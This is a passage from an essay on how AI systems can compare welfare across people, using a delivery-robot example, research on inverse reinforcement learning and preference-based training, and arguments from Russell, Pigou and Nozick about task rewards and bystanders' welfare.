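Caradonna and Raines prove that, if a group's preferences under risk are varied enough, every common unit is a fixed shift in probability, a percentage increase, or a combination of the two. Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product therefore differ only in which transfer counts as worth the same to everyone.

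Money doesn't always provide a common unit of welfare. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households face a choice between two taxes that raise equal revenue. Economists often measure a household's welfare by how much money it would need at fixed reference prices to be equally well off. By this measure, the total loss is about 1.55 under the first tax and about 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. But the households' figures don't share a common unit of welfare. After Caradonna and Raines convert them into utilities that do, the total losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax is better.

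### Too many units for the robot

To find a common unit for the delivery robot and the resident, we need a shift in probability that benefits both. Moving probability from the direct route to the detour helps the resident but lowers the robot's task reward, and moving it from the parcel option to the detour does the reverse. But replacing a mixture of the direct route and the parcel option with the detour can benefit both.

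The table lists the gains from replacing the whole mixture. If we treat these gains as equal, k is the task's gain divided by the resident's gain.

| Share of direct route in the mixture | Task gain | Resident's gain | k | Impartial robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.8 | 2.5 | 13.5 | Carries up the parcel |
| 50% | 23 | 7.5 | 3.1 | Takes the detour |
| 90% | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.08 | Passes under the window |

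Both parties gain whenever the share is between 20% and about 92.6%. k becomes arbitrarily large as the share nears the lower limit and approaches zero as it nears the upper limit. Every positive exchange rate therefore corresponds to some acceptable common unit. Each of the three options is the right choice under some of these units, so requiring a common unit doesn't narrow the choice in this example.

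If a neighbour takes the parcel inside, only the two routes remain, and shifting probability from one to the other always helps one party and harms the other. No common unit exists, so the theory can't justify adding their figures in the simplest kind of conflict between a robot and a bystander.

Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat utilities as amounts of one thing. They don't claim that comparable utilities reflect the "literal felicities" people experience, and they say that choosing among several possible units requires further economic or moral considerations. A transfer gives both parties a common measure, but doesn't show that it does them equal good.

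### What behaviour can't reveal

A designer can't discover the unit just by watching what people do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that infer rewards from behaviour. These methods have to assume how behaviour depends on rewards, for example that people always act optimally or that they choose better actions more often. Under the standard assumptions, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Even the frequency of people's mistakes doesn't reveal the scale, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the precision of choice. Learning the precision along with the rewards doesn't reliably solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an algorithm that learns people's rewards and their way of choosing together, and prefers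 simple explanations, will always allow some degenerate solutions.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred language models' preferences from their choices in three games. They had to set the scale of the weights on money, equality and the environment by convention, so they required the weights' absolute values to add up to one. The results therefore show only the relative importance of each objective.

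One parameter in their model does resemble a caring weight. It is the share of the weight on money that goes to the other player's payoff. If the share is 0.2 and inequality carries no weight, one token for the other player counts as much as 0.25 tokens for the model itself. But this is an exchange rate between tokens, and the other player may benefit more or less from a token. Abels and colleagues also adjusted the range of the environmental outcomes to match the average range of the players' earnings, and noted that this doesn't assume that an environmental unit and a token are equally valuable.

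Assuming that everyone chooses with the same precision is a way of comparing people, because it treats the noise in each person's choices as the common unit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes this assumption about users who rate language models' replies. It shows that even if the assumption is true, standard training can misjudge the group's average utility.

In a version of their example, 70% of users gain 1 point from a new reply and 30% lose 10, so the average change is −2.3. Each majority user picks the new reply about 73% of the time and minority users almost never do, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons. Standard training therefore ranks the new reply higher. Raising the minority's loss to 1,000 points would hardly change the data, because these users already reject the reply almost every time.

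Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses only which reply wins more often. They prove that it ranks replies by average utility if users' differences from the average are symmetrically distributed. In tests with simulated users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But in the example above, those differences aren't symmetrically distributed, and this method also picks the new reply because it wins 51% of the comparisons.

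Even a perfect measure of desire wouldn't necessarily measure welfare. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Pigou pointed out that people sometimes want things that then disappoint them. He also quoted Henry Sidgwick's observation that pleasures don't influence the will exactly in proportion to their size. A resident may long for a parcel and hardly enjoy it, or sleep through robot noise that damages their health.

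In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell is more optimistic about other kinds of evidence. If two people's brains and behaviour respond almost identically to a lollipop, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand times more. He also suggests using time as a common currency, for example by comparing pleasures with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad beliefs about these scales and learn more by observation.

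Robbins could still object that a brain scan measures the brain rather than welfare, and that waiting five minutes is worse for some people than for others. But Russell's evidence can be useful without an exact rate. If it makes thousandfold differences implausible, it gives the kind of range that Sen's approach requires, and that may be enough for many of a robot's decisions.

### Whose welfare the task reward represents

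A task reward doesn't measure anyone's feelings, so we can't use evidence about brains and enjoyment to work out how much it is worth. A delivery robot's task points, for example, are numbers that a programmer chose to make it deliver packages quickly. Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which attach no value to their own well-being. If we follow this proposal, the task reward stands in for the welfare of the robot's principal, the person or company it works for, so setting k means comparing the principal's welfare with the bystander's.

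Suppose each step takes one second and the robot's time costs the company £18 an hour, or half a penny per step. The detour then costs 2p. If the resident would accept £10 as compensation for a broken night, each of the 20 points they lose is worth 50p, or 100 task points. At this rate, the impartial robot takes the detour. It also carries up the parcel, because doing so costs another 25p and is worth £2.50 to the resident.

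This calculation replaces an arbitrary number with prices that someone could check, but money isn't welfare. A poorer resident might accept £2 for an equally bad night, which would reduce k from 100 to 20. The robot would still make the same choice in this example, but with smaller benefits it might carry up a parcel only for the richer resident. The company's 2p also doesn't affect anyone's welfare until it reaches a customer, worker or shareholder.

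The task reward can also be a poor measure of the principal's welfare. The robot loses one point per step whether it is carrying a catalogue or urgent medicine, even though a delay matters much more to someone waiting for medicine. Programmers may add points for intermediate steps to help an agent learn, but those points don't in themselves benefit anyone. A designer who compares the reward with bystanders' welfare should therefore ask who gains when the robot scores higher, and by how much.

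If the reward counted as the robot's own welfare, a programmer could turn any robot into what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster" by multiplying its task reward by a million. A utility monster gets so much more from any resource than others lose by giving it up that maximizing total utility means giving it everything. The robot would do its job exactly as before, but maximizing the impartial sum would now mean putting its smallest convenience ahead of preventing a resident's broken leg. Russell doesn't think we can dismiss the problem by saying that no such beings exist, since humans already treat themselves somewhat like utility monsters in relation to rats.

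Some artificial agents might one day have welfare, which would deserve some weight. But we couldn't use their rewards to measure how much they had at stake.
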